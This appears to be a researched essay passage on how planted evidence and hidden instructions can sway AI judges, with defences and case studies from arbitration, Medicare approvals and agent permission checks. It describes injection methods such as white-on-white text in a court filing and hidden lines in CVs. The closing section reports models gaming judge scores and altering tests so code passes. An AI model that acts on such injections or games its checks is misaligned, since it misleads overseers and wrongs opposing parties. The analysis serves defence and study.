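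No published experiment appears to have paid people to plant evidence for an AI judge. The closest is *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), in which participants wrote captions for 20 pictures. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. Each caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus, and participants earned $14 on average. They therefore had a financial stake in an AI verdict, but no outside evidence to alter and no opponent with an opposing financial stake.

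## Technical defences and how they were tested

Most of the systems in these laboratory tests had no specific protection against planted text. Some defences address injected instructions and others planted falsehoods. Most defences reduce accuracy somewhat on genuine evidence, because a system that discards suspicious pages will sometimes discard good ones.

### Training models to rank their instructions

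OpenAI trains its models to rank the sources of the instructions they receive. The system message comes first, then the developer, then the user, and last the output of tools, which includes any web page the model looks up. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking as a process of elimination. The model starts with every possible response and keeps those that satisfy the top source. It then narrows the set with each lower source in turn, skipping any source that would leave no response.

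Taken literally, this rule leaves a gap for an AI adjudicator. An employer who asks for a score between 1 and 10 has not ruled out any score in that range, so a hidden instruction in a CV to give a 10 does not conflict with any higher-priority instruction. The employer can close the gap by telling the model that the documents are evidence and that it must not follow any instructions in them.

To make the ranking hold up against attacks, Guo and colleagues had a second model write conflicting instructions, try them on the model in training and revise them. A short program then checked whether the model had followed the higher-ranked source. After this training, GPT-5-Mini withstood 88.2% of attacks by human testers who adapted to its responses, up from 63.8%. Its scores on science and maths tests stayed about the same, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71%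 to 66%. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model can otherwise score well by refusing anything suspicious, and an AI judge that did this would turn down honest claimants.

A simpler method is to mark the untrusted text, for example by putting special characters around it and adding a note that everything inside is data. If the marks are ordinary text, the author of a page can imitate them. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) studies marks that are not part of the text, so an author cannot type them. In one of its tests, adjusting the model's internal representation of the marked passage reduced successful attacks to zero. The model completed 70.0% of its tasks correctly under attack and 70.5% without an attack.

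How much a defence reduces a model's measured accuracy can depend on the test. One evaluation found that Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, was 68.5% accurate, compared with 82.5% for a model without that training. *Semantic Overlays* did not reproduce that loss on the same benchmark but found a similar one on another, where accuracy fell from 91.3% to 78.7%.

### Filters and adaptive attacks

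A filter is a separate program that inspects text before the adjudicator reads it and blocks anything that looks like an instruction. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that one filter, PIGuard, cut the success rate of a fixed list of known attacks to zero on every model tested. Many of the defences in that study gave much weaker protection once the attacks could change.

A filter for an AI judge also has to let legitimate evidence through. The web scans showed that news articles and tutorials often quote injected instructions, so a filter could remove the best source in a dispute about a prompt injection.

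In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, Meta-SecAlign and a third defence did well against fixed attacks, but that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases they had picked out as vulnerable, and the fixed attacks on 420. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also found that adaptive attacks work well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they tailored attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

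Developers have since published more results, and the rates have fallen. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Relying on human testers alone would have badly underestimated the risk. By August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Instructions hidden in web pages, files and other content, the kind an AI judge would encounter, succeeded 3.77% of the time against the same model.

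Anthropic's figures show that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, more than 99% of attackers would have succeeded within 25 tries, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. A bettor who can run a market's published model in private can try many attacks, so the 200-attempt rate fits their situation better than the single-attempt rate.

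The later Claude Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Even if the browser scenarios were independent trials, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google tests each defence by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail, first with the defence on and then with it off. The company combines fixed rules, trained filters and changes to the model itself. Gavish says attacks now succeed less often but gives no success rates.

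These developers mostly tested agents that can take actions, and they usually counted an attack as successful if the agent did something it shouldn't. None of the published rates appears to measure how often hidden text changes a verdict. A low attack success rate in a browser test is encouraging for AI judges, but a hidden instruction to reach a particular verdict fits the judge's task and may be harder to spot.

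### Why fixing the steps does not protect the verdict

Some designs limit what a model can do if it obeys an injected instruction. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six of them in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In the strictest, a model writes a complete program for the task before anything untrusted arrives. The program can then send untrusted text to a second model that has no tools. CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way.

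Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and sends the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step to the program, but it can change the text of the email.

An AI adjudicator's verdict is in the same position as the text of that email. A program for settling a bet might search for pages, have a model answer "yes" or "no" from them, and pay the winning side. An instruction injected into a page could not make this program settle a different bet or send the money to a new account, but it could still turn a "no" into a "yes", because the answer is meant to depend on the pages. Removing that dependence would also stop the adjudicator from using evidence.

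The same limit appears in the researchers' example of CV screening. A separate model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as years of experience, and an ordinary program ranks the forms. A hidden line in one CV can no longer make the system ignore the other candidates. It can still falsely claim 20 years of experience, but the applicant could also do that by lying openly in the CV.

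These designs are still worth using, since they confine the damage to one case and one answer. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. The loss might be smaller for an adjudicator, because the steps are nearly the same in every case and a human programmer can write them once.

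### Counting the answers from separate pages

Reading pages separately also offers some protection against planted falsehoods. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved pages into groups, has a model answer from each group alone and then combines the answers. For a yes-or-no question with one page per group, the simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. A planted page can then affect only one vote, however persuasive it is and whatever instructions it contains.

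Suppose a search returns nine pages and the true answer is "yes". One honest page contains the answer "no" by mistake, and all the planted pages also contain "no".

| Planted pages | Honest pages saying "yes" | Honest pages saying "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | "Yes" wins 6 to 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | "Yes" wins 5 to 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | "No" wins 5 to 4 |

The true answer is safe when the honest pages favour it by a margin larger than the number of planted pages. With two planted pages the honest margin is 6 − 1 = 5, so the true answer wins, but with four the margin is only 4 − 1 = 3, so it loses. If the one mistaken honest page had been correct, the true answer would have won 5 to 4 even with four planted pages.

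This guarantee holds only if one party controls no more than a limited number of the retrieved pages. That may be realistic for a famous event, since a poisoner would have to displace several newspapers from the results. It is less realistic when one operator runs about 150 websites, as the Pravda network does.

Pages that don't contain an answer to the question weaken the guarantee further. RobustRAG excludes any group of pages from which the model answers "I don't know". If seven of the nine pages are honest but contain nothing about the disputed fact, the answer planted in the other two wins 2 to 0. Counting votes therefore gives little protection in a data void, where a planted page is most likely to reach the judge. An adjudicator could require a minimum number of answers before giving a verdict, but this would leave more questions undecided.

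Most of the questions in these studies have free-text answers, which are harder to count. RobustRAG handles them by collecting keywords from the separate answers and keeping the common ones. When there was no attack, it answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Xiang and colleagues could prove that 38% of its answers would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, and their main tests assumed one planted page among ten. The proof did not cover the other answers, which might also have stayed correct under attack.

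*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to lose less information. It also has the model answer from each page alone, but then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The model writes its final answer from the original text of the largest group of pages whose answers do not contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, the system uses the one with higher-ranked pages. For a yes-or-no question, this is again a majority vote. The main proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the pages and assumes that the contradiction checker rarely errs. If the checker never errs, the proof extends to attacks on any share below half.

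Shen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on news questions, using ten pages, one of which could contain an injected instruction.

| System | Correct with no attack | Top-ranked page attacked | Lowest-ranked page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | 76% | 70% | 76% |

*ReliabilityRAG* reports similar trends for planted falsehoods. On honest evidence, the difference between the two defences was larger when the model wrote biographies, which scored 81 out of 100 without a defence, 80 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG.

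The ranking helps only if poisoners find it hard to reach the top. Xiang and colleagues declined to use rankings or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. Three of them later worked on *ReliabilityRAG*, which relies on search engines' long experience of fighting spam. That reliance seems reasonable for popular searches but much less so in a data void.

### Stopping attacks and getting the answer right

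A defence can stop the attacker's answer from appearing and still give a wrong one. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, compared several methods on three small models and three sets of questions, with one planted page among ten. They report each combination separately, and averaging the nine gives these figures for false passages of the kind that Zou and colleagues used:

| Method | Correct with no planted page | Correct with one planted page | Attacker's answer given |
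|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| CrAM | 73% | 57% | 34% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |

RAGSentinel, the researchers' own method, measures how each page shifts a second model's internal state when that model reads the page with the question. It flags pages that shift the state in an unusual direction and keeps at most half of the pages. RAGSentinel blocked the most attacks but also discarded useful evidence. Quan and colleagues point to one combination in which it lost no accuracy on honest pages, but in two others it lost 14 and 15 percentage points.

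On average, TrustRAG gave more correct answers under attack, although it also gave the attacker's intended answer more often. Accuracy is the better measure for bets with two outcomes, because every wrong verdict pays the wrong side, whether or not anyone planned it. But TrustRAG compares the pages with what the model learned in training, so its advantage might disappear on the recent events that betting markets cover.

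RobustRAG lost accuracy mainly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Without an attack, its accuracy there was 16 to 21 points below the undefended system's, because no single page contained the whole answer. A dispute that depends on a contract, an invoice and a delivery record would raise the same problem. Grouping the pages restores some of the missing context but leaves fewer votes, so each planted page can affect a larger share of them.

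RAGSentinel also needs an honest majority. In tests with one of the models, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one once about four of the ten pages were false.

*GuardRAG* (2026) treats close agreement between pages as a possible sign of tampering rather than as evidence of truth. It groups pages by meaning and removes clusters that look coordinated. It works less well when only a few pages are planted, because they may not form a recognisable cluster. It may also remove honest pages that agree closely, such as ten newspapers' copies of the same agency report.

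### Weighing sources and tracing where they got their information

An adjudicator could give some pages more weight than others. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a page's relevance to the question by a reliability score for its type of source:

score = relevance × reliability

In an example with invented numbers, a blog post with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.4 scores 0.36, so it ranks below an official report with a relevance of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9, which scores 0.63. In a test on 120 health documents, the method raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The result depends on the assumption that the system could identify weak sources from their labels.

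Weighting could correct the result in the nine-page example with four planted pages. If those pages are on unknown blogs that count for a quarter of a vote each, and the honest pages count in full, "yes" wins by 4 to 2. But if the poisoner publishes on a respected platform or alters a respected source, weighting makes the attack stronger, because a false entry on a trusted map would count for more than several accurate reports elsewhere.

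Someone also has to set the weights. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tests its method with scores assigned by a model and with fixed scores of 10 for Wikipedia pages and 1 for planted ones. It treats the fixed scores as an ideal case, since a real judge would not know in advance which pages were planted. CrAM, which reduces a model's attention to documents with low credibility, gave only modest protection in tests by Quan and colleagues. A human-written list of trusted publishers is harder for a page's author to influence, but it would exclude a local witness who was the only honest source.

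Repetition is another reason not to count all pages equally. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs an AI evaluator to trace each source's support for a claim to its origin. Ten sites that republish one press release count as one source, while two reporters who each gathered information at the same event count as two. By this rule, the articles that relied on Emanuel Fabian's report of the explosion would not have counted as additional sources. *GroundedGEO* (2026) uses a related test, accepting a marketing claim only if a sufficiently independent source supports it.

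Counting origins can also help a poisoner who lies about them. Suppose the six honest "yes" pages in the first version of the example all credit the same news agency, so they count as one source. If the two planted pages each cite a different invented eyewitness, they count as two sources. The mistaken honest page adds a third, and "no" wins by 3 to 1. Honest publishers often say where they got a story, and this rule would penalise them for it. An adjudicator would need some evidence that a claimed witness exists before treating a page as independent.

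None of these checks would necessarily catch a one-sided selection of true facts. For *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), researchers planted documents that argued for one side of a controversial topic. Human reviewers examined 252 of them and found that the supplied sources supported every verifiable claim. Such selection matters less for settling a bet on whether an event happened than for judging whether a product is safe or an applicant is suitable, where a judge can read only accurate statements and still miss most of the case for the other side.

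### Signed pages and archived copies

All these methods depend on knowing who published a page, and a model's impression of this is unreliable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence even when nothing confirmed the claim. A digital signature could confirm the source. The publisher signs the page with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the page came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since. An ordinary program should check the signature and pass the result to the model, so that nobody gains anything by merely writing on a page that it is signed.

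Signatures would help with several of the earlier cases. The Pravda page that Polymarket's timeline attributed to the Financial Times could not have carried the newspaper's signature. The forger of Fabian's email could not have produced a valid signature for the altered version, although a screenshot of a genuine email would also have lacked one. Most web pages are unsigned, so an adjudicator that rejected all unsigned pages would lose much of its genuine evidence.

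A valid signature doesn't show that a page is true. Thomas Germain could have signed his article about the hot dog contest, and a heated thermometer with a secure connection would have sent a reading that was authenticated but false. The insider's edit to the Ukraine war map would probably have carried the institute's valid signature, because it came through the institute's own system.

Archived copies add a record of what a page showed and when. They can reveal that someone rewrote a page after an event, or that a website shows an AI judge different text from what human visitors see. To detect the different text, the adjudicator has to save exactly what it read, because the website may have served a public archive the harmless version. Frequent copies of the war map would have shown the capture appear and then disappear by morning. But a judge that read the map in between would have found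 a genuine, current page from the right publisher. The later copies could have helped the losing traders only if they could still dispute the result.

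## AI systems that grant payments and permissions

Being able to dispute a verdict before it becomes final matters just as much outside betting. AI models now do part of the work of deciding who pays for defective building work in arbitration, whether insurers fund an operation, and whether AI agents may spend money or delete files. In some of these systems, the person who wants a favourable verdict writes all the evidence, and a human may have to check only unfavourable verdicts.

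### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties let a private arbitrator settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that runs such proceedings, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At launch, it handled only two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses, according to the announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By December 2026 it also accepted commercial disputes, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Both sides must agree to use it. The National Law Review described a limit of $25,000 per claim when the system handled only construction cases. The current rules contain no limit, but the $2,500 filing fee would make small claims uneconomic.

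Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AI considers only what the parties submit. A planted web page would therefore matter only if a party filed a copy as an exhibit. The claimant sends a statement and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The AI summarises the case, and both parties can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. The parties never see this draft. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and must sign the final version.

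The association says that the human arbitrator always decides the case. How far that is true in practice depends on how often arbitrators depart from the draft, and the association's rules and FAQ don't give a figure. The arbitrator normally has no more than five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments to issue the award. The AI also picks the arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement.

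Either party could gain from a wrong award, and the loser would have little recourse. A party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct a clerical or arithmetical error, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision, and the rules provide no appeal. A US court can set aside an award obtained by fraud, but it will usually let one stand that is merely mistaken. Parties worried about a wrong award can agree at the start that the award will be advisory.

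Courts may also object if a human arbitrator relies too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for this reason, in a case that did not involve the association's system. Law360 asks how anyone would detect such reliance if the award contained no obvious error such as an invented citation. The same question applies to an award based on poisoned evidence, because a decision that follows logically from a forged invoice looks normal.

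No case of evidence poisoning in the association's AI arbitrations appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the association keeps its cases confidential.

The closest documented attempt was made in a case before a human judge. Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed motions containing white text on a white background. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that the text instructed any AI reviewing the motions to agree with Elliott and grant relief that the clerk had denied. Judge Walter Spader, who was reading the file on paper, noticed unusual gaps and found the instructions. His order of 6 August 2026 appears to be the first US decision to punish such an attempt against a court. He withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's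 *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

The hidden text seems to have had no chance of working. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident database, states that the court does not use AI. The case shows that a litigant will try this just because a model might read the file.

### Approval of treatment under Medicare

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally paid for most procedures without approving them first. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI and other software to review requests for 13 services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as electrical nerve stimulators.

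The doctor or clinic seeking payment supplies the evidence. This includes recent visit notes, test results, the patient's treatment history and an explanation of why the treatment is necessary, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) that Medicare will generally pay the claim if the company approves the request. Medicare will deny the claim if the company refuses and the doctor goes ahead anyway. A doctor can also skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before payment.

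The agency requires a qualified clinician to review every refusal but not approvals, which it aims to make automatic "wherever possible". The review protects patients from a machine that wrongly denies them care, the error most critics of the programme fear. But a clinic that falsified its records would be seeking an approval, which no human has to confirm.

A clinic can also resubmit a refused request as often as it likes, and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician at the company. Honest doctors need these options because a refusal may be due to one missing scan, but a dishonest clinic can use them to learn which statement its request lacked and add it. The agency has planned to exempt from further review any clinic whose requests consistently meet its criteria, so a clinic that won a long run of approvals with false statements could stop being checked.

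The companies have a stake too, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves. That share is as much as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. They earn nothing from a refusal that a patient or doctor successfully appeals. The agency also cuts the pay of companies with poor quality scores, but records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit show cuts of only 5% to 10%. At a 20% share, refusing a $5,000 procedure would earn a company $1,000, and the largest cut would still leave it $900. The agency can also expel a company that is often wrong, which is a more serious threat.

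The trial started badly. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson describes letters in which the agency confronted four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the promised three. Hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone took four to eight weeks, whereas patients had previously completed the whole procedure in about two. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that officials say advance approval reduces fraud and controls costs, while doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous".

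Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned the agency about a month before the launch that its software would not be ready. The company planned to approve every request until the software was ready. It called this plan "the only path available", according to records that EFF released. While the plan was in force, a clinic would have gained nothing from a false record, because an honest request for the same treatment would also have been approved.

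WISeR was still running in early December. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal it, according to Hanson. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the programme going was due to expire on 11 December.

No case of evidence poisoning in WISeR appears to be public either. EFF's account of about 1,000 pages of agency records describes delays, refusals, software failures and reports of harm to patients, but no submissions that were falsified or designed to manipulate the model. Clinics have cheated Medicare for decades without AI, so prosecutors might treat a false record in this programme as ordinary fraud without mentioning that a model had read it.

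### Automatic approval of an agent's actions

AI agents, which use a model to carry out a task step by step, create far more permission decisions than courts or insurers do. A coding agent may propose running a command on its owner's computer, and a shopping agent may propose paying a bill. In the cautious design, the agent asks the user each time. Many products now let the user delegate these decisions to a fixed list of permitted actions or to a model that checks each proposed action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers an "auto mode" in which a model does the checking.

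The approving model reads the user's request and the proposed action. Some designs also show it the web pages and files that the agent has been reading, so anyone who wrote one of them is supplying evidence. That person might want a payment, a password or a change to someone's software. A human confirms only the actions that the approver refers to them. There is no formal appeal, so a wrong approval can be corrected only if the user can undo the action. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can unsend an email, and cryptocurrency payments are rarely recoverable.

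A designer can protect the approver by not showing it the pages the agent read. If the user asked for a bug to be fixed and the agent proposes to buy a licence, the approver can see the mismatch without reading the page that prompted the purchase. But without the pages, the approver cannot tell whether the licence is necessary, so it has to refuse or ask the user. An arbitrator cannot be protected this way, because the disputed documents are the only basis for the award.

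People have already published web pages designed to trigger payments by agents, but not by the other two systems. One was the fake documentation page that got four models to pay for a licence in Zscaler's test, though Zscaler reported no real losses. Requiring the user's consent for every purchase would have prevented all four payments.

### What delegation gains and what it risks

Supporters of AI judges have a good case on cost. The American Arbitration Association says that its early construction cases finished 20% to 25% faster than usual and cost at least 35% less. For someone owed $20,000, the savings could decide whether a claim is worth bringing. A model also applies the same rules to the last case of the day as to the first, and it cannot take a bribe, as Andrew Hall argued for betting markets.

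The model has no stake in the verdict and cannot be bribed, but the organisation that runs it can have a financial interest in the outcome. A WISeR contractor chooses its own software and earns more when that software refuses more requests, so it has a reason to favour refusals even without a bribe. The association is better placed because it collects its fee whichever side wins.

Consistency has a cost too. Suppose a certain misleading way of presenting an invoice would fool one human arbitrator in twenty. A firm that used it in 100 cases before 100 different arbitrators would expect to win about five of them dishonestly, and would run 100 risks of being caught. If all 100 cases went to one model, the trick would work in nearly all of them or in nearly none. When nobody knows which, the average result is the same. But someone who can test tricks beforehand need only find one that works.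 With 20 different tricks, each with an independent 5% chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the firm could then use that trick in every case.

The American Arbitration Association sells a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit a dispute and receive a non-binding simulated decision. Dechert, a law firm, writes that the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the association's AI arbitrator. The association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the two are separate products, and that the simulator is for planning and settlement. A party that learns its claim is weak may well settle, which saves everyone money. But it could instead use the simulator to test several versions of its evidence and see which one wins. The test would be imperfect, because a real case includes the opponent's documents and a human arbitrator.

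Repetition also helps the defence. Once someone discovers a trick, the operator can change the system for all future cases and search old ones for the same pattern, which is hardly possible with 100 arbitrators who kept no record of their reasoning. This is the strongest part of the claim that an AI judge can be audited, but it requires the operator to have saved the exact documents the model read and to let an outsider examine them. EFF had to sue to obtain records on WISeR, and it says little is known about the AI systems the contractors use. In the association's cases, even the parties cannot see the AI's analysis.

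The right speed is harder to judge. An agent's payment can be final within seconds, before the agent's owner could object. But delay also does harm. Under WISeR, some doctors told the agency about patients crying in pain while they waited for a decision. A sensible compromise is to match the delay to how hard the decision is to reverse. An approver can let an agent edit a file immediately but hold a large payment for a day. The association's process does nearly the opposite, allowing weeks for submissions before anything is decided and almost no time to challenge the award afterwards.

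### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The usual response to these concerns in all three systems is a human check. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the human arbitrator is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies". This makes the arbitrator accountable for errors but doesn't show that the arbitrator would notice them.

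Judge Spader caught the hidden text because he happened to read on paper and noticed the odd spacing. Sören Auer, the conference reviewer, also found hidden text by chance, but then wrongly blamed the authors. Both were reading the original documents. A reviewer who starts from an AI's summary is less likely to notice anything strange, because the summary leaves out the odd spacing and anything else that seemed irrelevant.

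An AI's recommendation can also sway the person who is supposed to check it, and EFF cites research on this as a reason to doubt WISeR's safeguard. The trial's record partly supports that doubt. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. A clinician should have reviewed every refusal, but the agency still wrote to the company about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. They do suggest that requiring human review does little to guarantee its quality.

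Human review is probably weakest where decisions are most frequent. An arbitrator who signs one award has time to open the exhibits, but someone who has to confirm an agent's every command may approve the fiftieth without reading it. An approver model, which isn't subject to fatigue, could then be the safer choice for routine steps, with the human reviewing only a few irreversible ones.

Reviewers also need to be able to detect the manipulation. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge and another to the machine* describes how CoCounsel, the company's legal product, guards against hidden text by reading only an image of each page, the same precaution Keuper tested on papers. This does not expose a forged delivery note that looks genuine. To detect the forgery, an arbitrator has to know or find out what was really delivered.

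No operator of these systems appears to have published a test of how often human reviewers correct drafts based on falsified evidence. The association could run one by giving its arbitrators some drafts based on deliberately falsified exhibits, mixed in with honest ones, and counting how many of the falsified ones they correct. Without such a test, human confirmation is a reasonable precaution, but its effectiveness is unknown.

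### What an opposing party adds

If a builder in a construction dispute claims to have delivered 200 windows and the customer received 150, the customer was at the site and knows the delivery note is false without needing any skill in detecting forgeries. The customer also has money to lose and a right to answer. In the earlier payoff condition, such an opponent lowers p, the chance that tampering changes the verdict, and raises q, the chance of a penalty.

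The judge in the Connecticut case recognised this protection when he compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court, which the rules forbid because the other side cannot respond to it. But the judge found the text, not the opposing party, and an opponent who cannot see hidden text is no better at exposing it than anyone else. According to Thomson Reuters, another judge, Scott Schlegel, has warned that hidden instructions could also target the opponent's own AI tools. A lawyer who relied on such a tool to read thousands of pages from the other side might never learn about an important page.

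The association's rules do not give the respondent a full right of reply. The claimant's reply may include new evidence, and a respondent who has made no counterclaim has no scheduled submission in which to answer it. The respondent can still comment when the AI produces its summaries, and the human arbitrator could presumably allow more time, but a claimant with a doubtful document has a reason to hold it back until that reply. If a respondent agrees to the process but then files nothing, the case still goes ahead and the AI reads only the claimant's side. A brief chance to answer any new exhibit would solve the first problem but add a few days to the case.

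In WISeR, nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to challenge a clinic's request for approval. The patient usually wants the request approved too, and often could not tell whether the clinic had exaggerated a test result. Medicare bears the loss but has no first-hand knowledge of the consultation. The contractor has a financial reason to doubt the request, which makes it a partial substitute for an opponent, but it can see only the clinic's file. Paying the contractor for refusals also encourages it to doubt honest clinics, whose patients then wait or go without treatment.

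A doctor or patient can appeal a refusal through Medicare's existing process, but nobody at the clinic will appeal an approval the clinic obtained with a false record. Only an audit, an investigator or an informant inside the clinic is likely to get that approval reversed. In many other permission decisions, the people with reason to object to an approval may not see the evidence behind it. Rejected job applicants do not see the winner's CV, and the owner of an AI agent may be asleep while it works.

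Where no natural opponent exists, an organisation can appoint one. It could pay investigators to check a random sample of approvals against the original laboratory records, and reward them for each false one they prove. They would need the original records because rereading the same false note in the submitted file would tend to produce the same verdict. If they checked one approval in 50, with each record selected independently, a clinic that falsified 100 records would face an 87% chance of having at least one examined. The investigators would still have to detect the lie in the records they examined.

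### When the judged party is an AI

Developers often train one model on the verdicts of another. The model in training answers a question, a judge model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a pointless phrase happens to earn a high score, training reinforces it, even if nobody intended to cheat. The developer can also run far more attempts than any litigant could rehearse.

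*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* traces its discovery to a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and produced only short opening phrases of the kind that normally precede a solution, because the AI judge was marking those phrases correct. Developers of leading models have also reported cases in which a model learned to pass the tests on its code without doing the task, sometimes by altering the tests. Altering the tests is closer to evidence poisoning, because the model changed the material on which the verdict was based.

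Such training also has no opposing party unless the developer supplies one. A second judge that the model never trained against, or a person who reads a sample of the answers, can reveal a gap between the score and the quality of the work. For some questions, a developer can avoid the weakness by replacing the AI judge with an ordinary program, as OpenAI did when it trained models to rank their instructions. But few disputes over building work or medical need can be settled this way.
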